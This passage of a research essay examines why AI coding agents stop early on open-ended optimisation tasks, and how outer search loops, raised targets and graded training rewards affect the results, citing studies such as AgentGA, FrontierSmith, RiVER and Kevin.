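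Most of the agents were probably still improving when they stopped. Eleven of the 14 found their best score in the final fifth of their attempts. If the attempts had not been getting better, the best one would have been equally likely to fall anywhere, and only about three agents would have found theirs so late. The agents stopped after a median of two attempts without an improvement, which is weak evidence that no further improvement was possible. If each attempt has a 30% chance of improving the score, two in a row will fail 49% of the time.

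A much longer search, described below, found a better development score than the single agent in 11 of the 14 contests, so the agent's stops in those 11 were premature as defined earlier. The longer search matched the agent's score in two of the other contests and did worse in the third.

Across the 14 contests, the longer search typically ended less than 1% ahead of the agents that stopped. But a small difference in score can make a large difference in a contest's ranking. In the contest where the agent stopped after 29 attempts, the longer search's development score was only 0.85% better, yet its entry beat 99% of the human teams, while the single agent's beat 73%.

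### What relaunching adds

The longer search was AgentGA itself, an outer loop that keeps launching new agents. It runs three lines of work in parallel. Each round, it starts a new agent in each line with an empty conversation and asks for only three attempts. The agent usually receives a copy of an earlier agent's files, including its code, notes and record of attempts. If the new agent's solution beats the best one in its line, it replaces it. The loop ends after 20 rounds, or after three rounds in a row without a new best score overall.

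Three lines of 20 rounds, with three attempts per round, make 180 attempts, the same allowance that the single agents had. But 98.2% of the agents asked for three attempts made at least three. Many made more, and the median search reached 240.5 attempts.

Tan and colleagues also ran a version in which every new agent started from scratch and inherited nothing. They entered the final solutions from all the versions on Kaggle:

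| Arrangement | Scored attempts, all 16 contests | Average share of human teams beaten |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one conversation | 694 | 61.2% |
| Fresh agents, nothing inherited, usual stopping rule | 1,271 | 65.8% |
| Fresh agents, nothing inherited, all 20 rounds | 4,007 | 67.3% |
| Fresh agents with inherited files (AgentGA) | 3,286 | 71.1% |

Restarting from scratch and keeping the best result therefore accounts for perhaps half of the gain over a single agent. The order of the three arrangements (one agent, fresh agents, fresh agents with files) is statistically significant. The contribution of the inherited files is less certain because its margin of error includes zero.

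To get its higher scores, AgentGA spent 20.7 times as much on the language model as the single agent did, or $9.69 per contest compared with about 47 cents. When Tan and colleagues stopped each AgentGA search after as many scored attempts as the single agent had made, AgentGA did better in 3 of the 13 contests with directly comparable scores and worse in 8. At equal token use, it did better in one and worse in 12. They conclude that AgentGA's advantage comes from continuing the search rather than from being more efficient at equal budget.

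So the single agents were working well when they stopped. EdgeBench kept agents working for 12 hours and similarly found that one continuous run beat the best of six two-hour runs. A long conversation seems to be a good way to search, as long as the agent keeps going.

More searching doesn't always produce a better program, even when the score rises. In one contest, the test data came from a later period than the training data, but the development score used randomly chosen rows from the training period. Over successive generations of one line, the development score improved by 10% while the share of human teams beaten fell from 31.5% to 26.0%. Danluu's blog post *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes the same problem in a program for matching text patterns. An agent worked on the program's speed for a month, and the program became heavily fitted to one set of benchmarks.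 The agent's optimisations became more general only after it was warned about a second set it couldn't see.

### Short runs and narrow searches

Removing the limit on turns doesn't prevent early stops either. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents seven simulated robot tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. Each agent wrote a program to control the robot and could test and revise it in the simulator with no limit on turns. Four models ended their runs with programs that succeeded in 13% to 30% of trials. An outer loop that repeatedly sent a coding agent back to improve stored versions of the program reached 70%.

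The best of the four single runs used GPT-5.5, generated about 18,000 tokens and cost $3.19. The outer loop used the same model, generated 3.14 million tokens and cost $2,821. Elmaaroufi and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary search was necessary to close the gap. The single agents did stop far below what was reachable, but the loop cost almost 900 times as much, so the comparison can't show that the loop's particular design was needed. Telling the same agent to continue whenever it stopped might have closed part of the gap for much less.

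An agent can also use its whole budget and still stop exploring. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents try to improve other agents, such as one that handles a shop's customer requests. The coding agent could change anything in the target agent's program, including its prompts, tools and order of steps, and could evaluate the result eight times. Across 105 runs, the coding agents strongly favoured rewriting prompts. On tasks that depended on tools, they usually found their best version before the halfway point.

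The longer paper version of *VeRO* (2026) groups the edits by the evaluations that separate them. After the first evaluation, the agents changed prompts more than half the time, and the variety of their changes dropped sharply. *VeRO* suggests that they fell back on prompts after more ambitious changes had failed.

Increasing the number of evaluations from 2 to 32 had mixed effects. On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the score rose from 11.9% with two evaluations to 19.5% with eight, then fell to 17.0% with 32. On the shop task, the score rose throughout the range, from 41.2% to 52.8%. On science and mathematics questions, it hardly changed. Each setting had three runs, so the fall on GAIA may be due to chance. Still, stopping after eight evaluations would not have lowered an agent's score on GAIA, but would have lowered it considerably on the shop task.

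*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) had agents compete against each other, so there was no score at which a program was finished. In each of 15 rounds, two agents had up to 30 turns each to edit their programs, which then played a game such as poker or a tank battle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually took 23 turns, while GPT-5 and o3 typically stopped after about 15 turns. All three were among the strongest players, and the researchers found no correlation between editing habits and win rates.

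Part of the reason may be that many of the turns produced no evidence. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, whereas o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about one in five. An agent that doesn't test its changes can't tell whether another turn would help. (These models date from 2025, and newer ones may test more.)

The agents also rarely recovered from a defeat. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. The researchers interpret this as a failure to rethink a losing strategy. Some of the drop would appear even without such a failure, because an agent loses more often to strong opponents and faces the same opponent in the next round.

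### Raising the target

The simplest remedy for agents that stop too early is to ask them for more. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6. They gave it three mathematical optimisation problems, each with a description, a weak starting solution and a script that scored new solutions.

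One problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii. The starting arrangement scored 0.96. The agent reached 2.50, called this a good result and was ready to stop. The researchers then told it that the best known score was 2.6359 and that they believed it could do better.

The agent had been searching for the circles' positions and calculating their radii separately. A discussion on GitHub led it to optimise both together, which raised the score to 2.619. It then repeatedly made small changes to its best arrangement and optimised it again. After 16.6 hours in total, it reached 2.63598844, just above the published record of 2.63598308.

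Another problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, involves splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. Subtracting each number in the second set from each number in the first gives a list of differences, and the aim is to choose the sets so that no difference occurs too often. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} are better because they produce four different differences.

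For very large n, the agent describes the first set with a step function instead of listing its numbers. The height of each step is the share of numbers in that region that belong to the set. A script calculates the score from this function, and lower is better. The best published score was 0.38087532.

| Message in the run | Event | Agent's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | Agent declares a final result and stops | 0.38087447 |
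| 252 | User asks for more rounds and larger improvements | 0.38087447 |
| 319 | Five new searches with 180 steps find nothing better | 0.38087447 |
| 324 | Agent tries a curve with 270 steps | 0.38087278 |
| 353 | Agent tries 360 steps | 0.38087064 |
| End of the run | Agent has gone up to 750 steps | 0.38086945 |

When the agent stopped at message 231, it had beaten the published score and used three methods to check that no small change to its curve would help. That check may well have been correct, but it covered only the kind of curve the agent was already using. Any curve with 180 steps can also be drawn with 360 by cutting each step in two, so the best 360-step curve is at least as good as the best 180-step one. Liu and colleagues report that, before the prompt, the agent hadn't considered adding steps. It remained sceptical afterwards, and the idea that worked was one it tried only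 as a "final creative approach".

The prompt increased the agent's lead over the published score about sevenfold. But the gain was only 0.0013% of the score, and most of the last part of it took another 12 hours. That may be worthwhile for a mathematical record but not for most engineering work. On the circle problem, the score rose by 5.4% after the prompt.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. Liu and colleagues tested only three problems and describe the prompt's effect on two of them. They report one run per problem and no control runs, so an agent that received only the word "continue" might have done just as well. The circle prompt also included encouragement and a fact about what others had achieved, along with the request to keep working. The agent also had web access and later found a page that mentioned a score of 2.635977, so it might have learned what was possible without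 the prompt.

Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes a case in which further work gained almost nothing. A Claude-based agent repeatedly rewrote its own program for packing 27 circles, and the program found an arrangement that beat a 2011 record by 0.023%. The company's researchers then ran every version of the program 50 times from different starting layouts. The first version, which cost $2.48 to produce, reached the record arrangement in 10% of attempts. About $12 of further rewriting raised this to 14%.

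In 50 attempts, that is five successes against seven, a difference that could easily be luck. Running the first version 22 times would have given a 90% chance of finding the arrangement at least once, so the agent could have stopped rewriting there and run that version more often.

### Outer loops in practice

A user who doesn't want to watch for each stop can include the request to continue in the instructions. OpenAI's *Iterate on difficult problems*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, has a prompt for this. The agent first finds the command that scores the current output. It then makes one improvement at a time, reruns the command, and records the scores and what it changed. The log matters in long runs because the agent or a later session can consult it instead of relying on the conversation.

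The prompt tells the agent to continue until both the overall score and the average score from a model acting as judge exceed 90%, and not to stop at the first acceptable result. OpenAI advises users to state such a rule because work on hard tasks often drifts when the prompt only says to keep improving. Goal commands in coding tools, such as the loop with a second model described earlier, enforce a similar rule from outside.

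Like the 8-hour limit in the scheduling example, such a target makes the objective closed-ended. But a modest target can produce more work than an unlimited one. The data scientist Max Woolf reports such a case in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026). He wanted a faster version of UMAP, an algorithm that simplifies large datasets. His first prompt told Claude Opus 4.5, in capital letters, to keep optimising until the benchmarks stopped improving and the code was as fast as it could be. The agent adjusted a few settings, gained little speed and stopped.

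In his next prompt, Woolf told the agent to measure the current speed and then make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast, "ideally as fast as possible". He also told it to report each result against the original speed and forbade it to tamper with the benchmarks. This time the agent reached the target and kept going. Woolf claims that over several months and successive models he got speedups of 2 to 20 times, depending on the kind of program. This is one practitioner's report. The two prompts also differed in several ways, so the target may not explain the different results.

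Anthropic's engineers make a similar claim. In *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*, Wang, Attard and Issac G. (2026) report that the 75th-percentile wait before a user could type on a newly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55 seconds. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), Claude worked best when it had a number to beat. Running times varied too much, so the agents counted processor instructions instead, and an automatic check rejected any change that raised the count. These are a developer's claims about its own model. They also can't show how long the agents would have continued alone, because the engineers set the goals and approved every change.

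Developers also use loops like the Ralph loop that EdgeBench tested. Metaview's *Improving React page performance with AI agents* describes one for speeding up a web page. Each new session tried one idea from a shared file and added the benchmark result to it. The slowest frames became about 76% faster. As in AgentGA, no single agent had to decide when the whole search was over.

Evolutionary search takes the decision to stop away from the model. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. Such a system stores a population of programs with their scores. An outer loop selects some of them, prompts a language model to propose a changed version, scores the result and decides whether to store it. For example, if the population contains programs that run in 10, 8 and 7 seconds, the loop might pick the 8-second program, receive a variant that takes 6 seconds, and drop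 the 10-second one. The loop repeats this process until the budget runs out.

Keeping several programs is useful because the current leader may be a dead end. In 8 of the 14 AgentGA searches that lasted at least ten rounds, the line that finished best was not leading at the midpoint. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found that most branches of their search were dead ends, and they argue that following only the leader would have missed their best program.

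AlphaEvolve stores and selects pieces of code, whereas AgentGA and RHO launch a complete agent run at each step, so the agent can test its changes before it submits them. Some other systems also retrain the model during the search. Liu and colleagues used no evolutionary loop and slightly beat the published results of such systems on all three problems they tested. But their agent could read about those results on the web, and on the Erdős problem it built a store of more than 110 candidate solutions by itself.

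### Why agents stop

Running out of context explains little about why agents stop early. When Tan and colleagues' single agents stopped, the median conversation filled about 60% of the model's context window. Only one of the 16 conversations had grown long enough for the harness to start shortening it. The two agents that used all 180 of their allowed attempts ended with conversations of 138,000 and 124,000 tokens, not much more than the median of about 114,000 for the 14 that stopped early.

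A long conversation can still do harm before it is full. On the circle problem, Liu and colleagues' agent considered an optimisation method at message 62, then proposed it at message 548 as something it hadn't tried yet. On their third problem, it ran the same method more than 15 times with poor results. This kind of forgetting makes an agent waste turns repeating itself, rather than stop. AgentGA's fresh conversations may still have helped, but its agents also received much smaller requests. Asking one agent for three more attempts, 60 times in the same conversation, would separate the two effects.

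Not knowing what score was achievable could explain why the agent accepted 2.50 on the circle problem until it was told of 2.6359. It doesn't explain the Erdős run, where the agent had been comparing its results with the best published score for some time and stopped soon after beating it. The published score may have served as a pass mark there, like Simon's aspiration level. The prompt then raised that mark.

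Woolf's target also fits this reading. A target of 1.2 times the speed doesn't show how fast the code could become, but it does show that an agent below it hasn't finished. Failing tests likewise showed the agent in the 19-day run on a pass/fail task that work remained. The instruction to run 180 attempts was just as clear, yet most agents disregarded it. Agents may respond more to a required result than to a required amount of effort, but these cases involve different models and tasks, and nobody has compared the two kinds of target directly.

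In some runs, the agent was right that returns had fallen. Three of the 14 agents that stopped early in Tan and colleagues' experiment had reached a score that a far longer search couldn't beat, and most of the others missed a gain of less than 2%. Cognizant's first program was already good enough. But Tan and colleagues' prompt asked for 180 attempts and set no penalty for using them, so the agents applied a standard of "good enough" that the task hadn't given them.

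That standard could come from training. Tan and colleagues suggest that models have been trained on long tasks, but rarely on tasks with hundreds of experiments, and so conclude too early that they are done, though they say they haven't tested this. Woolf similarly guesses that developers train coding models mainly on pass/fail problems and seldom on optimisation. A trained habit would explain why agents noticed the unused allowance and stopped anyway, and why models took different numbers of turns in the same CodeClash harness. But all of these studies used finished models, so they can't connect the habit to the rewards a model received. Researchers would need to train the same model on different objectives to test that connection.

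## Training on closed-ended and open-ended problems

The closest study to that experiment is *FrontierSmith* (He et al.), which trained the same models on closed-ended and on open-ended programming problems. Training on open-ended problems led to much better scores on open-ended benchmarks. However, the trained models wrote one program per problem and could not revise it, so the study measures how good a model's first answer is, not when an agent stops.

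### Opening a closed problem

Programming contests with pass/fail tests supply tens of thousands of training problems, whereas the open-ended benchmarks FrontierCS and ALE-Bench together have fewer than 300. He et al. created additional open-ended problems by having a language model rewrite closed-ended ones. The model could change the goal, restrict the outputs, generalise the inputs, or combine these.

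A contest problem might ask whether a set of switches can satisfy a list of conditions, each about two switches, such as "A or B must be on". A fast method can answer this. Changing the goal means asking for a setting that satisfies the conditions with the fewest switches on. If the conditions are "A or B" and "A or C", turning on B and C works, but turning on A alone is better. With thousands of switches, no known fast method always finds the best setting.

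The cable network mentioned earlier is an example of restricting the outputs. Suppose a central town lies 5 km from each of four outer towns, and neighbouring outer towns are 7 km apart. The greedy method keeps laying the shortest cable that doesn't close a loop, so it connects each outer town to the centre, using 20 km of cable in total. The shortest network takes 22 km if no town may have more than three cables, and 24 km if the limit is two.

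Five towns are easy to check by hand. With thousands of towns, the greedy method no longer guarantees the best result, because a short cable laid early can use up a connection that the network needs later. If each town can have at most two connections, the network becomes a single line through every town, and the task becomes a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities).

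Known fast methods may stop working when a problem's inputs are generalised. One example is the problem of choosing the largest possible committee in which no two members are in conflict. A fast method finds the largest committee if the candidates come from two departments and every conflict is between departments, but no fast method is known if any two candidates may be in conflict.

Mathematicians know from decades of study that these examples are hard. There is no such evidence for problems that a language model produces. He et al. had a model check each generated problem for an objective with no known optimum, several plausible strategies, and a score that could rank solutions. The check wrongly accepted 9 of 100 ordinary contest problems and wrongly rejected 19 of 100 FrontierCS problems.

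### Idea divergence

An open-ended problem that a model always solves in the same way is of little use for GRPO, because similar attempts get similar rewards. He and colleagues therefore measure a problem's idea divergence, the probability that two independently written solutions use different strategies:

d(c) = P(strategy(s₁) ≠ strategy(s₂))

Here c is the problem, and s₁ and s₂ are the two solutions. To estimate d, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write ten solutions and GPT-5.4 judge which of the 45 possible pairs differed in their core idea. If seven solutions are greedy and three use random search, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, and the estimate is 21/45, or 0.47. If only one solution differs from the rest, the estimate is 9/45, or 0.2.

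A second estimate compares the solutions' test scores. For each pair of solutions, it squares the difference in score on every test, averages the squares and takes the square root. If one solution scores 0.5 and 0.9 on two tests and another scores 0.8 and 0.5, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and the result is √0.125, or about 0.35. The estimate for the problem is the average over all pairs.

Each round of synthesis started from 1,000 problems. The researchers kept the 100 rewritten problems with the highest first estimate, had agents build tests and evaluators for them, and kept the 50 with the highest second estimate. Four rounds produced 200 problems. (He and colleagues also report that only 10% of candidates survived the building of tests, which is hard to reconcile with keeping 50 out of 100.)

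In a comparison of ten problems per source, the first estimate averaged about 0.4 for FrontierCS, ALE-Bench and the synthetic problems, and 0.14 for closed-ended contest problems. The synthetic problems scored high partly because they were selected for high divergence. Having many possible methods also doesn't make a problem open-ended. Programmers can sort a list in many ways, but all of them produce the same correct order. He et al. call divergence a necessary but not sufficient sign of open-endedness.

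### An evaluator for each problem

One agent wrote the tests for a new problem, another wrote the evaluator, and each used the other's work to find errors in its own. The standard scoring formula, described earlier for the scheduling example, is:

score = max(0, ±(result − baseline) / max(result, baseline))

The sign is plus if a larger result is better and minus if a smaller one is better. For example, if the goal is to maximize the value collected and the baseline collects 40, a solution that collects 50 scores 10/50 = 0.2. The score approaches 1 as solutions improve, but no particular score counts as a pass.

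Some of the synthetic problems cap the score. In one published example, the program has to build a list of words from as few commands and letters as possible. The score is the baseline's total of commands and letters divided by the solution's total, up to a maximum of 2. To build "haha", "ahaha" and "hahahaha", the sample solution creates "ha" and "a" and then joins pieces together. Its total is 8, while the baseline's is 20. The ratio of 2.5 already exceeds the maximum, so improving the solution further would not raise the score. A second published example caps the score at ten times the baseline.

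### The training comparison

He and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, for 100 steps of GRPO with eight attempts per problem. For the closed-ended condition, they drew 200 problems at random from HardTests, a collection of 47,136 contest problems, and used a binary reward for passing every test. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes this use of tests as standard for training models to code.

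The open-ended conditions used graded rewards on the 200 synthetic problems, on 172 human-written FrontierCS problems, or on the 40 ALE-Bench problems. A control condition used the FrontierCS problems but drew each reward at random. Each cell below gives the average score over five attempts per problem, then the score counting only the best of the five.

| Training problems | FrontierCS, 9B | FrontierCS, 27B | ALE-Bench, 9B | ALE-Bench, 27B |
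|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.80 / 5.00 | 7.70 / 13.91 | 327.22 / 327.22 | 352.52 / 498.00 |
| Closed-ended, pass/fail reward | 5.38 / 11.19 | 11.20 / 18.37 | 397.18 / 512.83 | 529.12 / 922.50 |
| Synthetic open-ended | 10.62 / 15.73 | 19.82 / 29.38 | 633.58 / 782.30 | 661.64 / 938.10 |
| FrontierCS | 11.17 / 16.29 | 13.98 / 21.92 | 558.49 / 762.28 | 543.80 / 843.80 |
| ALE-Bench | 10.64 / 15.70 | not run | 657.40 / 750.15 | not run |
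| FrontierCS, random reward | 3.04 / 6.93 | not run | 376.82 / 466.73 | not run |

For the 9B model, closed-ended training raised the average FrontierCS score by 3.58 points and synthetic open-ended training raised it by 8.82. On ALE-Bench, closed-ended training did only slightly better than training with random rewards.

The 9B model scored highest on FrontierCS when trained on FrontierCS problems, but the same problems were used to test it. When trained on synthetic problems instead, it scored within 0.55 points of that result without having practised on the test problems. The 27B model scored higher on both benchmarks when trained on the synthetic problems than when trained on the FrontierCS problems.

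All of these models still score far below the human experts' 95 on FrontierCS and the human average of 1,260 on ALE-Bench. The 9B base model's average and best ALE-Bench scores are identical, so its five attempts tied on every task, possibly because none of its programs worked. Much of the gain from training may therefore come from learning to write a valid program that beats a simple baseline, rather than learning to refine a good one.

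### Why the closed-ended run did worse

He and colleagues conclude that the gains require both open-ended problems and meaningful rewards. The random-reward run supports the claim about rewards. The evidence that the problems must be open-ended is weaker, because the closed-ended run differed from the synthetic one in both the problems and the type of reward. The researchers didn't try graded rewards on closed-ended problems or pass/fail rewards on open-ended ones.

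A pass/fail reward may have provided too little to learn from. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports modest gains from such rewards, such as an increase from 47.3% to 51.0% on a set of contest problems. It suggests that one reason is the silent groups described earlier, in which all attempts pass or all fail. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that all G attempts get the same reward, which also covers graded rewards. The chance is the sum of p^G over the possible rewards, where p is the probability of each reward.

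Suppose a model passes 90% of the time. With a pass/fail reward, the chance that eight attempts all get the same reward is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or 43%. If the passing programs are spread evenly over three levels of quality and the reward distinguishes them, the chance is about 3 × 0.3⁸, or 0.02%. A model could therefore learn more in 100 steps from a graded reward, even if open-ended problems had no other advantage.

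The researchers also selected the synthetic problems carefully but drew the closed-ended ones at random. In an extra run, they trained the 9B model on 200 rewritten problems without applying either filter. It scored 8.57 on FrontierCS and 564.4 on ALE-Bench, still well above the scores from closed-ended training. Selection therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap between synthetic and closed-ended training on FrontierCS and 30% on ALE-Bench.

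The reporting method inflates the scores of every trained model. He and colleagues evaluated each model after every ten steps and reported its best result on each measure, so a row in the table can combine results from different stages of training. Picking the highest of ten noisy results raises a score even if the model hasn't improved. This may explain part of the random-reward run's gain of 1.24 points over the base model. It matters less when comparing trained models with each other, since all had the same advantage.

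The ALE-Bench results also come from only ten tasks, and they depend on the measure used. On average, the 27B model scored 132 points higher after synthetic open-ended training than after closed-ended training. When only the best of five attempts counted, the lead shrank to 15.60 points (938.10 against 922.50), and closed-ended training beat training on FrontierCS problems. On ALE-Bench, then, the model trained on closed-ended problems could write programs almost as good, but less reliably. An agent that can submit several programs and keep the best would lose little from closed-ended training on these tasks. But on FrontierCS, the best-of-five gap remained large, at 29.38 against 18.37.

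Other researchers can't easily repeat the full experiment. The public repository from He and colleagues has the training code and ten of the synthetic problems, but not the programs that generate more.

### Changing only the reward

Graded rewards can be used on closed-ended problems too. *RefineRL* (2026) defines a reward by how many tests a program passes before its first failure. A program that first fails on the seventh of ten tests gets 0.6 under a linear rule, 0.36 if that fraction is squared, and 0 under a pass/fail rule. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) also studies rewards of this kind. Partial credit on a closed-ended problem still reaches its maximum when a program passes every test, so it rewards getting closer to a correct program but not improving one that is already correct.

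An experiment in *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reward while keeping the optimisation problems the same. The paper's generators produce ten kinds of problem, including travelling salesman routes, meeting schedules and packing items into a knapsack. A 7B model writes the answer itself, such as an ordered list of cities, instead of a program that finds it. A valid answer receives a reward of up to 1, based on its quality relative to a good reference solution, and an invalid answer loses 1.5 points.

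In a later version of this work, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, compared that graded reward with a binary one:

| Training | Valid answers | Average quality, invalid answers counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 14.6% |
| Binary reward | 86.6% | 17.8% |
| Graded reward | 93.1% | 46.6% |

Binary training almost tripled the share of valid answers but barely raised the average quality. Dividing average quality by the share of valid answers gives a typical valid answer a quality of about 21% after binary training and 50% after graded training. The untrained model's figure is 49%, although its few valid answers came mostly from two of the five task categories. The binary reward apparently taught the model to produce any valid answer it could, and such satisficing is to be expected when the pass mark is very low. A stricter pass mark might have led to better answers.

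A graded reward doesn't guarantee good solutions either. After training on travelling salesman problems alone, the model in *NP-Engine* produced a valid route every time, but the average quality was only 29%, meaning the routes were roughly three and a half times as long as the reference. This may be partly because going from an invalid route to a valid one of 29% quality raises the reward by 1.79 points, while going from there to the reference adds only 0.71.

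Lin and colleagues compared ways to reward models for writing programs. They trained Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B on 12 AtCoder heuristic contests that aren't in ALE-Bench. One reward was the program's raw average score, and another gave 1 to the best of 16 attempts and 0 to the rest. Their own method, RiVER, ranks the attempts on each test input separately. The best attempt gets 1, invalid ones get −1, and the others get between 0.5 and −0.5 according to rank.

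Ranking prevents inputs with large scores from dominating the average. Suppose program A scores 9,000 on a large input and 10 on a small one, while program B scores 8,900 and 90. A has the higher average, although its score is only about 1% higher on the large input and B's is nine times as high on the small one. The extra credit for the best attempt addresses the problem that many ordinary programs can together outweigh one excellent program. If the excellent program has an advantage of 1 and eight similar ordinary programs have an advantage of 0.2 each, training reinforces the ordinary approach more in total, by 1.6 to 1.

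| Model and reward | ALE-Bench rating | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 845 | 56.1% | 49.2% | 40.4% |
| Raw score | 903 | 56.7% | 49.3% | 40.2% |
| Best attempt only | 926 | 55.1% | 49.0% | 41.2% |
| RiVER | 987 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 43.3% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, untrained | 805 | 49.2% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| Raw score | 886 | 53.3% | 48.0% | 32.8% |
| Best attempt only | 915 | 53.3% | 49.1% | 32.5% |
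| RiVER | 962 | 54.7% | 49.7% | 34.3% |

(The ratings use a different measure from the ALE-Bench results of He and colleagues, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.)

Rewarding only the best attempt gives just two reward values, but it led to slightly higher ratings than using the raw score. The standard rises as the model improves, because an attempt has to beat the model's other current attempts to earn the reward. In *Forge*, the binary reward had a fixed, easy standard, and quality suffered. Both results fit the idea that a fixed standard limits learning more than having only two reward values does. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested this idea directly.

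### Effects on pass/fail tasks

Training on open-ended problems might make a model worse at ordinary programming. He et al. tested their models only on open-ended benchmarks, so their results don't show whether this happens. The last three columns of the table above do, at least for short problems, because they cover LiveCodeBench and USACO, which are collections of contest problems with pass/fail tests.

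Lin and colleagues found little sign of harm. Across six reward designs, two models and three benchmarks, the largest drop from the untrained model was one percentage point. RiVER improved every result, by an average of 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.5 for GLM-Z1-9B. The researchers say that gains from raw scores don't transfer to pass/fail problems. That holds for Qwen3-8B, but GLM-Z1-9B also improved on all three benchmarks with raw scores, by 0.4 to 4.1 points.

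*Forge* found similar results outside programming. Graded training on optimisation problems raised the model's average on five tests of logic, mathematics, science and instruction following from 50.4 to 53.6. Training the same base model on closed-ended mathematics problems raised it to 53.9, and training on both kinds of problem raised it to 54.2. The combination also improved the quality of the model's optimisation answers from 46.6% to 51.3%, but slightly reduced the share of valid answers.

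The training method mattered much more than the kind of problem. When Li and colleagues had the model imitate a larger model's solutions to the same optimisation problems, without reinforcement learning, its average on the five tests fell to 38.4.

None of these tests involved an agent working in a repository. A model trained to maximise a score might still do worse at fixing bugs, for example by rewriting working code to make it faster, and single-answer contest problems wouldn't reveal that.

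### Longer runs on some open-ended problems

He and colleagues measured how long agents work, but they used finished commercial models, not the ones they had trained. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, each in its own harness, ten problems from each of four sources. On ALE-Bench, each agent averaged more than 100 turns and 3 million tokens per problem. These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very long runs. On the synthetic problems, Claude averaged 113 turns and 6.3 million tokens. Runs on the closed-ended contest problems were much shorter.

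Runs on FrontierCS problems were short too, although those problems are open-ended, so the lack of a known optimum is not enough to keep an agent working. The format can't explain the difference in run length between FrontierCS and the synthetic problems, since both use the same format and the same program to run and score solutions. The variety of possible strategies doesn't explain it either, because idea divergence was almost the same, at 0.40 for FrontierCS and 0.42 for the synthetic problems. With only ten problems per source, the selection of problems may have affected the result. A long run also isn't necessarily productive, and the comparison of turns and tokens doesn't include how much the agents' scores improved during the runs.

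He and colleagues didn't test whether open-ended training makes an agent work longer. Their trained Qwen models never received a score they could respond to and never had to choose between submitting a program and improving it. A model given tools and a budget might write better first programs after this training but still stop as early as it did before.

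## Training over many turns

The models in the previous section wrote one program per problem. A model can also train on whole runs, in which it submits a version, sees the score and tries again. The developer must then decide how much credit each version gets, which affects whether the model learns to keep improving its work or to settle for a safe version.

### Dividing credit between versions

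Suppose an agent submits four versions of a program, which score 0, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.6. The first version crashes and the second works. The third is a rewrite that scores lower than the second, and the fourth improves the rewrite and scores highest. The table shows the reward each turn would get under six schemes.

| Scheme | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turn's own score | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
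| Final score for every turn | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Best score for every turn | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sum of present and later scores, discount 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Largest present or later score, discount 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Pass mark at 1.0 | 1 | 1 | not reached | not reached |

If the reward for each turn is only that turn's score, the rewrite at turn three gets a lower reward than the version before it, even though it led to the best program. A model trained this way becomes more likely to make changes that raise the score immediately.

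The final-score and best-score schemes agree here only because the best version came last. If the last two versions had come in the opposite order, the final score would be 0.8 and the best score would still be 1.6. A final-score reward therefore encourages caution once the agent has a good version, while a best-score reward lets it experiment without risking a lower reward. Both schemes give the crashed first version as much credit as the fastest one.

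A discounted sum adds the scores of later turns to each turn's own score, halving their weight for each turn of delay. Turn two gets 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.8. The crashed version gets 0.9 because working versions followed it. But the sum also rewards repetition. If the agent had resubmitted its working version at turns three and four, turn two would have received 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, almost as much, even though the program would be no better.

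Taking the largest discounted score removes the reward for repetition. But at a discount of 0.5, the 1.6 at turn four counts for only 0.4 at turn two, so turn two gets a credit of 1.0 whether or not the improvement comes. A discount of 0.8 would raise that credit to 1.02.

If the pass mark is 1.0, the run can end at turn two, before the agent writes the better version. *Beyond Binary* (2026) trains models for code generation this way, ending each run when the program passes the tests or the turns run out. A model trained under this rule can practise repairing failed programs over several turns but never practises improving one that already passes.

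### Kevin

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), from Stanford and the AI company Cognition, trained the open model QwQ-32B to write kernels over four turns. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch version) / (running time of the kernel)

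The baseline was the standard version of each operation in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. On this scale, a failed kernel would score 0, and kernels running at 0.7, 0.5 and 1.3 times PyTorch's speed would score 1.0, 0.8 and 1.6.

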